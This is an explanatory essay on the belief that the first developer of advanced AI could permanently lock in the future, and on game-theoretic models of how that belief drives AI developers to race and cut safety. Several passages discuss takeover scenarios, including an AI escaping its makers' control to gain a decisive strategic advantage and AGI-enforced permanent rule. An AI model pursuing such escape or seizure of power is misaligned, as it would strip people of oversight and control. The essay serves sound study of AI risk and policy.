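# Belief in winner-take-all lock-in and the incentive to race for advanced AI

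## What does the belief in winner-take-all lock-in say, and where did it come from?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it also hold the lock-in belief, which is that its first developer will be able to fix the long-run future to its liking. Lock-in is a state of the world in which some values, institutions or rulers become fixed for a very long time, possibly millions of years. A contest is winner-take-all when the first to finish gets nearly all the value.

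The belief matters mainly because it might change how the companies and governments that hold it behave. A developer who thinks that coming second means living permanently under a rival's rules has a reason to hurry, possibly by doing less safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the current version of the worry. Some people think that the first country to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) could attain global dominance, and that prospect could itself set off intense competition between the United States and China. Arguments on the subject tend to conflate whether the belief is true, whether racing would follow from it, and whether it actually influences anyone, though a person can consistently answer yes to one of these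 questions and no to the others.

### Three claims in one

The belief combines three claims: the first developer of advanced AI gets a decisive lead over everyone else, it can make that lead permanent, and its values determine what the permanent arrangement looks like.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, which some people count as a decisive lead, but the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own. Permanence also does not require a single winner. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a world where defence is so much easier than attack that several powers keep what they have indefinitely. An AI that escaped its makers' control could gain a decisive lead and make it permanent without its makers' values having any influence.

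The shortest route to a decisive lead is AI that does AI research. A system good enough to improve its successor produces a better researcher, which improves the next system faster. Rendall and colleagues extend this loop to chips and the capacity to manufacture them. The acceleration widens a head start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader stays about 1.4 times ahead however long the race lasts. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (twelve months, then six, then three), then after a little over 23 months the leader's capability has doubled five times and the follower's not quite twice, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.4 to nearly 9. MacAskill has this kind of growth in mind when he writes that even a small lead could soon become a decisive advantage.

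The leader must still turn AI capability into power over other people. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that advanced AI might cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, combines military and economic means in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). As Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, summarises it, a coalition of democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a less warlike path in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became most of what matters economically, a company with 0.01% of the world's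 resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was not too likely and would require the change to be both fast and unexpected.

According to MacAskill, past rulers failed to achieve permanent lock-in because they died, could not precisely determine the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes afterwards. He argues that AGI could remove all three limits. For example, a dominant power that wants a constitution to last could train an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It could give that AGI authority over the military and police systems, including the job of stopping anyone from building disloyal ones. It could also store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) in many places, and reload the original to check whether later systems have drifted as they learn and change. MacAskill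 compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and consult them directly.

The rulers might also never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it, and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A regime could also pass the point of no return well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. If it can secure itself for ten years, it can use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

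The claim about the winner's values requires more than the same people or the same AI staying in charge. The developer has to be able to make the AI pursue the developer's goals, and also has to be the one who ends up holding the power. In the 2014 discussion, Grace made the related point that the United States might plausibly have used the atomic bomb to dominate the world, but that a small group inside the project would have had a hard time doing so. A company that builds the decisive system may likewise lose control of it to its government. A winner could also choose not to lock anything in. MacAskill allows that even a world dictator might cede power or reflect at length on what to do with it, though he expects less reflection from someone whom nobody can challenge.

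Mateusz separates four theses that advocates of an American race usually assert together. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that, other things equal, it would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it. The third is that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment. The fourth is that trying is still the best option for the United States once rivals react, whether by starting projects of their own or, at the extreme, by striking first. Only the fourth implies that the United States should race, and someone could accept the other three and reject it.

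### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, contributed the idea of machines designing better machines, but not the idea that one side would win. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. If America and Russia built the first two machines, he expected the machines to confer and join themselves into one, "a possible route to world government". He ultimately wanted a single machine controlled by the United Nations, and his guess for the date was 1978.

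*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good also called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who repeat the line often drop the condition.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave competition a more prominent role. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that bans on automation would fail because its economic and military advantages are so large that if one government outlawed the next step, someone else would take it. But he did not think that being first to build the kind of machine Good described would put anyone in control. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

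The philosopher Nick Bostrom linked the idea of a decisive lead to that of permanent control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Bostrom held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form one. An agency could become a singleton by gaining a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and using it to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought a singleton might then be "perpetually stable", if surveillance and other security technology let it prevent challenges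 from within.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this lead its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other things big enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such a lead depends on the period, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might do little today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because a power that could wreck its rivals would not necessarily be able to rule them.

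A government with a temporary military edge may choose not to use it, for the same kind of reason that people rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argues that many of the factors that keep humans from using such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system.

For some time, the claim that lock-in would be permanent was thinly argued. Holden Karnofsky, whose "most important century" essays popularised the idea that transformative AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, made the case at length and is the source of the AGI-enforced constitution. It counts a feature of the world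 as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. MacAskill quotes this definition in his Forethought essay and prefers it to the alternatives. It is looser than the word "lock-in" suggests, because it allows for continued change. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after superintelligence. The hegemon's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country it was could still affect how good the far future is.

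MacAskill introduced value lock-in to general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The overview *What is lock-in?* reports that he developed the idea from the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, the concept of writing and the prospect of AGI. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that the only scenario offered that seemed remotely capable of causing lock-in was Bostrom's, in which one AI races ahead of everything else. MacAskill's 2025 essay relies on more mechanisms, including the design of new beings and the settlement of space, though he says he is not confident such events will occur. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

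According to Mateusz, the case for racing toward a decisive advantage became prominent only in 2024, through Amodei's essay and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of "decisive economic and military advantage". That same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

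### Lock-in and ordinary market dominance

Talk of an "AI race" predates 2024, and much of it was ambiguous. When a US House committee recommended in 2020 that the country focus on winning the race, it could have meant a competition for markets and military contracts like many before it, rather than the winner-take-all race that the lock-in belief describes.

A company can believe that AI will be a winner-take-all market, and spend accordingly, without believing anything about lock-in. AltaVista was a leading web search engine in the late 1990s, and Google displaced it within a few years. Even if AltaVista had kept its place, Google's founders could have started another company, and their children would have grown up under the same laws. A patent race is closer to lock-in, since the first to file takes nearly everything, but patents expire. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage when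 one state fails badly: rivals overtake it, other states may intervene, its people emigrate, foreign technology gradually enters, and happier societies nearby serve as a model for reform. Most of these limits have equivalents in markets. A bad singleton would face none of them, because nobody would be outside it.

### Four terms from the theory of races

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the right is one, because a driver who alone switches to the left meets oncoming traffic. Everyone driving on the left is another, so a game can have more than one equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for the players.

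In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither competed than if both did. For example, two corner shops might be deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay shut, each makes £1,000 a week. If only one opens, it makes £1,200 and the other makes £700. If both open, they share the same customers, pay more wages and make £900 each. Each shop therefore makes more by opening, whether its rival is shut (£1,200 against £1,000) or open (£900 against £700). So both open, and each makes £100 a week less than if both had stayed shut.

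Changing one number turns the game into a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. If opening alone brings in only £950, because Sunday wages use up the extra takings, an owner who is sure the other shop will stay shut prefers to stay shut too, and opens only for fear of being the one left with £700. Both shops staying shut is an equilibrium, and so is both opening. A credible promise would be enough to keep both shops closed on Sundays, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each owner would have a reason to break the promise the same week.

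A courier who earns a bonus for arriving first can drive faster to improve the chance of getting it, but doing so also makes a crash more likely. AI developers face a similar trade-off between safety and speed, because a rival may pull ahead while they spend months testing a system and learning to control it. The courier's crash mostly hurts the courier and people nearby, while an AI disaster could harm every competitor. The courier will drive faster for a larger bonus, and a developer who believes in lock-in sees the whole future as the prize.

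## Why would a bigger gap between winning and losing make developers less careful?

A developer can gain speed by taking risks. The worse it would be to finish second, the more that speed is worth, while a disaster would be no worse than before. Rendall and colleagues argue that if every party racing to build superintelligence puts enormous value on getting there first, the world has less time to work on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intended), and the parties move people and money away from safety research.

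The verbal argument doesn't show how much safety developers would give up, or whether a small gap would reduce safety at all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned the argument into a game simple enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend that game.

In the game, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's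 safe win as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small advantage if μ is 10 but enough for the weakest possible team to match the strongest if μ is 1.

### Two teams, then any number

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, nothing goes wrong and each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

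The other team can make the same calculation, so the cuts continue until both are at 0.5, which is the Nash equilibrium. A further cut to 0.4 would give a team 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. At the equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful.

The general solution uses the same two quantities. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n, and one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

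- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The extra speed matters only when the team would otherwise have finished just behind the best of its rivals, and such near-ties are rarer when capabilities are more spread out.
- Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

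In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1. Enmity appears in the gain from cutting corners and nowhere in the loss. That is the whole reason why a larger gap between winning and losing makes the teams less careful.

With μ = 1 and two teams, the chance of disaster is 0 at e = 0.5, 33% at e = 0.75 and 50% at e = 1. Up to e = μ/n, the teams take every precaution, even though each would rather win than lose. Beyond that threshold, the risk climbs quickly. The argument in words gives no reason to expect such a threshold.

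Adding teams lowers the threshold. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60% at e = 0.5 and 80% at e = 1. A team's own recklessness hurts it only when it would have won anyway, which happens one time in five if five teams are equally placed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result with a different model. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Past a certain market size, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

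### Where the lock-in belief enters

Armstrong and colleagues use payoffs that already run from 0 to 1. Undoing that scaling makes it easier to see what a belief about lock-in would change. (The rewriting that follows is an explanation of their model and does not appear in their report.) Let W be what a developer expects if it wins, L what it expects if a rival wins safely, and D what it expects from a disaster, all in whatever units the developer likes. Then

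e = (W − L)/(W − D).

The top of the fraction is the winner-loser gap, and the bottom is the gap between winning and disaster.

Suppose a company values winning at 100, a rival's win at 70 and a disaster at 0, which makes its enmity 0.3. Its directors then come to believe that the winner will determine the long-run future, and that they would dislike what this rival would do with it. They still value winning at 100 and a disaster at 0, but they now value a rival's win at only 10, which raises the company's enmity to 0.9. If every competitor changes its values in the same way, the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 44% with two teams, and from 33% to 78% with five.

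The directors might instead conclude that winning is worth far more than they had thought, while the values of losing and disaster stay the same. If W is 1,000, L is 70 and D is 0, then e is 0.93, because the difference between losing and disaster is small compared with the value of winning.

But multiplying all three numbers by ten, to 1,000, 700 and 0, leaves e at 0.3 and the teams exactly as careful as before. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the 2013 model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and also find that multiplying the winner's and the losers' payoffs by the same factor doesn't change anyone's best choice. So in this model, believing that AI is enormously important is not by itself a reason to cut corners. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases whoever builds it, and who thinks a disaster would forfeit those cures, has a lot to gain from a safe outcome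 and relatively little from winning.

The lock-in belief is not sufficient by itself either. Suppose two people are both certain that the first developer will settle the future permanently. One thinks her main rival would choose much the same future as she would, and rates a win by the rival at 95 out of 100, so her e is 0.05. If everyone in the race felt that way and nobody knew who was ahead, the formula with μ = 1 would give full safety with as many as twenty teams. The other person expects the rival to set up a permanent dictatorship, and rates its win at 5. If two teams felt that way about each other, the chance of disaster would be 47%. Lock-in makes this disagreement about the rival matter more, because a bad winner would be in charge permanently rather than for a few decades.

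Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a comparable split in a model of states. A trailing state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile state that is close behind will skimp on safety and take the risk.

Enmity (e) can in principle exceed 1, which means a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. They also use e to capture how bad a disaster would be along with everything else, whereas some later work, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uses a separate variable for the harm from a catastrophe.

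### When the sheer size of the prize matters

The claim that scaling the payoffs changes nothing holds only if every consequence grows along with the prize. Fines do not grow with it, and neither does damage to a company's reputation that loses it a fixed number of customers.

A small addition to the 2013 model shows how much this matters. Suppose a regulator charges each team, whether it wins or not, an amount F for going from full safety to none, and proportionally less for a smaller cut. The loss side of the calculation now includes the fine, and the equilibrium becomes

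s = (μ/e) × (1/n + F/(W − D)).

Five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would choose a safety level of 0.2 without any fine. With the fine F set at 10, safety rises to 0.3 if the difference between winning and disaster is 100, to 0.21 if it is 1,000, and to 0.201 if it is 10,000. The fine and the enmity are the same in all three cases, but the fine has less effect when the teams have more at stake.

Current American law has fines of this kind. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California counts a developer as large only if its gross revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum fine per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.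 Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) warns that the amount may be trivial compared with the companies' revenues and market values. The fine is even smaller compared with what a developer expects to win if it thinks the prize is the long-run future, and a fine a hundred times larger would do little more to deter it.

A penalty that takes away the prize does not have this weakness. An earlier California bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have barred developers from deploying models that failed defined safety tests, according to Stanford Law School. A developer cannot win with a model it is not allowed to deploy, so the more it hopes to win, the more it would lose from a ban. The ban would have to be enforceable, though, against a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

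In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) also find that fixed amounts stop mattering, using a different type of model. Their developers copy whichever strategy seems to be doing better, as in models of evolution, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In every round of the race, each developer works either safely, which costs money and is slower, or unsafely, and the two split a modest income from the products they already sell. Whoever finishes first wins the big prize. Unlike in the 2013 model, a setback ruins only the developer who took the risk.

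Once the prize is large enough compared with the income along the way, the result no longer depends on that income or on the cost of safety work. It depends only on how much faster unsafe work is and how likely it is to end in a setback. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers drift into it whenever the chance of a setback is below about 78%. Below 33%, the group as a whole does better by taking the risk. Between 33% and 78%, developers still drift into unsafe work even though they would all be better off working safely. A grant that paid for all the safety work would not change either threshold, because safety work would still take time, which is what holds careful developers back in this race.

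Han and colleagues also point out that people who believe there is a race may feel obliged to cut corners, whether or not the race is real.

### What the teams know about each other

The case described so far assumes that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this was fairly close to the state of AI research when they were writing, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. They then solved the model for two other cases.

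In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. The weakest teams therefore take the largest risks, because cutting safety is their only way to catch up. When μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

In the public-information case, everyone knows everything, and only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, where e is enmity. Overtaking becomes worthwhile when s rises above Δ/e, so the leader keeps its safety level at that threshold. A leader who is 0.3 ahead picks a safety level of 0.6 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if enmity is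 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the three formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 73% | 79% | 78% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this always holds. Two moderately hostile teams that would have taken every precaution without this knowledge run a 56% risk once each learns its own capability. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. When capability matters more (μ = 2) and two teams have an enmity of 1, the risk is 33% with private information and 42% with public information.

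The private case also weakens the earlier point about trust. As e falls towards 0, the risk with two teams and μ = 1 falls only to 33%. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formula. At very low enmity, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of about x, so the scores are all close to zero. If the stronger team took slightly more care, it would lose to the weaker team, which takes less care. Two teams that would be happy to see each other win can still end up in a dangerous race, because neither can tell whether taking more care would let a less careful team win.

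All of this assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced that assumption with a number they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, two states have equal chances of winning however hard they try. As it grows, the better performer becomes more likely to win, and in the limit it is certain to win, as in the 2013 model. They argue that luck matters a good deal in new technologies, and give the example of graphite as a neutron moderator (a material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue). Soviet scientists, though behind overall, discovered that graphite would work before Enrico Fermi became the first to use it, but they failed to apply their discovery.

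They find that lower decisiveness nearly always means lower risk. If cutting corners hardly changes who wins, states have little reason to accept the danger. Public information becomes worse than private information only in highly decisive races between very hostile rivals. In other races, knowing where everyone stands helps, because a state that is far behind can see that gambling is pointless. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information.

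One historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40. The episode is good evidence that states rush when they wrongly think they are behind, but weaker evidence about safety, since building missiles quickly doesn't necessarily mean building them carelessly.

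Secrecy looks worse in models where competitors can react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that can see each other's internal systems only after a lag. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain pacing, which means deliberately going slowly enough for safety work to catch up. In the 2013 game, each team chooses only once, so it can learn that it is behind but cannot respond to a rival that has started to hurry. I would not draw a general rule about secrecy from any of these models.

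How much the lock-in belief encourages racing depends on decisiveness, meaning how surely the fastest developer wins, as well as on how much the winner gets. Someone who is convinced that the first superintelligence will settle the future, but who also thinks luck will decide who builds it, has a lot at stake and little to gain by rushing.

### How much of the hurry does the prize explain?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much the prize contributes. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. The share for safety research stays at 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, which choose how careful to be,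 these companies choose how fast to go. Speed is dangerous because a company that hurries reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge.

A disaster at any company wipes out all of them. If no disaster happens, every company keeps something and one also wins a prize. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the prize. The size of that improvement depends on κ (kappa), which plays the same role as decisiveness.

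Gan asks when a company would accept one more month of delay. The benefit of the month is a reduction in hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike, added up over the whole period. Call that reduction V if all N companies wait together. A company that waits alone reduces the total by only V/N, since it produces only one Nth of the hazard. It also loses two things. One is r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. The other is κ(N − 1)π/N, because its odds of winning get worse, where π is the prize's share of everything the surviving industry is worth. So it waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

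V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

If a rule slowed every company equally, no company's odds would change, so the industry should wait whenever V is at least r.

In Gan's baseline there are three companies, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

- 0.25% is ordinary impatience, which would be there under a common rule too.
- 0.50% comes from the shared risk. A company that waits bears the whole cost of its own delay, while its rivals enjoy most of the extra safety.
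- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

The companies therefore refuse delays that would be well worthwhile for the industry as a whole. The period lasts 18 months for them, but would last 69 months under a common rule. The table gives Gan's results for these two cases and for three changes to the contest.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
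|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Early arrival twice as decisive | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed has no effect on who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The baseline is a long way from winner-take-all. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize. Doubling κ raises the factor by which a year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival from 2.5 to about 6. That is enough to push research to the maximum the model allows.

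Changing the size of the prize has a similar effect. In the baseline, each surviving company keeps one unit and the winner gets a prize of three more, while a disaster leaves them all with nothing. The winner therefore ends up with four units and each loser with one, which is an enmity of 0.75 in the terms of the 2013 model. Shrinking the prize to one unit lowers enmity to 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Raising it to nine units increases enmity to 0.9 and the chance of catastrophe to 81%. Gan's prize is commercial leadership, not control of the future. But a developer who believes in lock-in would presumably expect the losers to get less, and might well think that a lead of a few months is decisive, and both of these raise the hurdle.

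The 7.5% comes from a calibration that Gan calls illustrative, and is not a measurement. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose κ so that the model would produce that speed. Impatience and shared risk account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3%, and the calibration assigns all of the rest to the contest. If companies also hurry for a reason the model leaves out, such as pressure from investors, the 7.5% includes that effect too.

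The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which of two causes is removed first, the contest itself or each company's disregard for part of the danger it creates. Racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and the common rule 6%, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first, so that speed no longer affects who gets the prize, lowers the chance to 12% and closes 91% of the gap. If each company is first made to count all of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the danger is three times as responsive to any private reason for speed. Gan gives the average of the two orders, 65%, but I do not think there is any special reason to treat the average as the right answer. Either change alone would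 remove most of the danger.

The level of danger matters even more. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. Below about 12%, impatience and shared risk are enough by themselves to make companies go at least as fast as Gan assumed. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5 to 10%. Those figures are not directly comparable, because they do not assume a race at full speed, and Gan expects the estimates would be higher if they did. Still, a company whose leaders privately put the danger that low could race just as hard without believing in lock-in.

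## If an uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone, does racing still make sense?

For most people, an AI that escaped everyone's control and destroyed civilisation would be worse than a rival's victory. It would harm the winner and the loser alike, so fear of it could plausibly stop a race. Several researchers have built models in which a shared catastrophe can be far worse than losing. In most of these models, a bad enough catastrophe makes mutual restraint possible, but in one, its severity has no effect on the race.

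### The disaster that cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan imagines two states deciding when to deploy an AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of an AGI that works as intended, I is the cost of deploying it, and S is the follower's share of the value. The AGI works as intended with probability π. If it doesn't, each state suffers damage D. The expected payoffs are

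leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it disappears when a state subtracts one from the other to see whether it would rather lead or follow. Leading is better whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π),

and D is nowhere in that formula. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 100 and S is 0, so that the follower gets nothing, as in the strictest version of the lock-in belief. A state would rather lead than follow once V passes 20. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when V passes 120, because a 50% chance of V must outweigh I plus an expected loss of 50. Between 20 and 120, each state deploys to avoid being second, even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the range. If D rises to 1,000, the bottom stays at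 20 but the top moves to 1,020.

He concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a limited AI disaster that people survive, would not slow the race by itself, because it would only persuade governments that D is larger. That seems too narrow, because a disaster would presumably also make them think that failure is more likely. The probability of failure does not cancel, since the leader collects the prize only if its AGI works. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the point at which a state prefers leading rises from 20 to 100.

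Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows where the result comes from. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first expects to survive, because the threat of retaliation deters its rival. The payoff from waiting is therefore about zero, with no damage term, and the threshold for a first strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 120 with the same numbers. The only difference in Tan's AGI race is that waiting doesn't preserve the peace, because the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of ruin.

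His equations have no outcome in which nobody deploys, so suppose we add one and value it at 0 for both states. At V = 60, leading is worth −30 and following is worth −50, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first. A state that expects its rival to wait will also wait, because 0 is better than −30. This is a trust dilemma, like that of a shopkeeper who opens on Sundays only because he fears the other shop will. The same holds for every V between 20 and 120. Above 120 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because deploying is better than the status quo even if the rival waits. Up to 220, though, both states would still do better if neither deployed.

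Tan defends his assumption by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He also assumes that the AGI becomes safer the longer people work on it. If half of the remaining danger disappeared every two years, π would be 0.5 after two years and 0.75 after four, so two states that both waited would gain a great deal. But he compares leading and following at a single moment, when one of them is about to deploy, so the comparison leaves out that gain.

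### When restraint can be answered with restraint

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, models an earlier decision, in which two countries choose at the same time between a baseline speed and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other’s chance of coming first is x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe.

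The table uses invented values: A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3.

| What the two countries do | Payoff to this country if c = 10 | Payoff to this country if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With c at 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, a country that trusts its rival to stay at the baseline would rather stay there too (60 against 46), so they are in a trust dilemma. In general, a country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 16 here, and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a trust dilemma (called a "coordination game" in the study) if it is smaller.

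If the rival accelerates, the loss cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, and the country does better by 16 in both columns if it accelerates too. In both models, then, a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. The models differ on whether a rival might do anything else.

A believer in lock-in would set B lower. If B is 0, the gain from accelerating rises to 20, so c has to be higher for restraint to be stable. But the gain can never exceed half the difference between A and B, because x can't be below zero. Once c is more than half that difference, mutual restraint is stable however much speed a country could gain by cheating. That condition is still demanding, because c is an expected harm. If acceleration adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the harm from a catastrophe has to be more than five times the difference between A and B.

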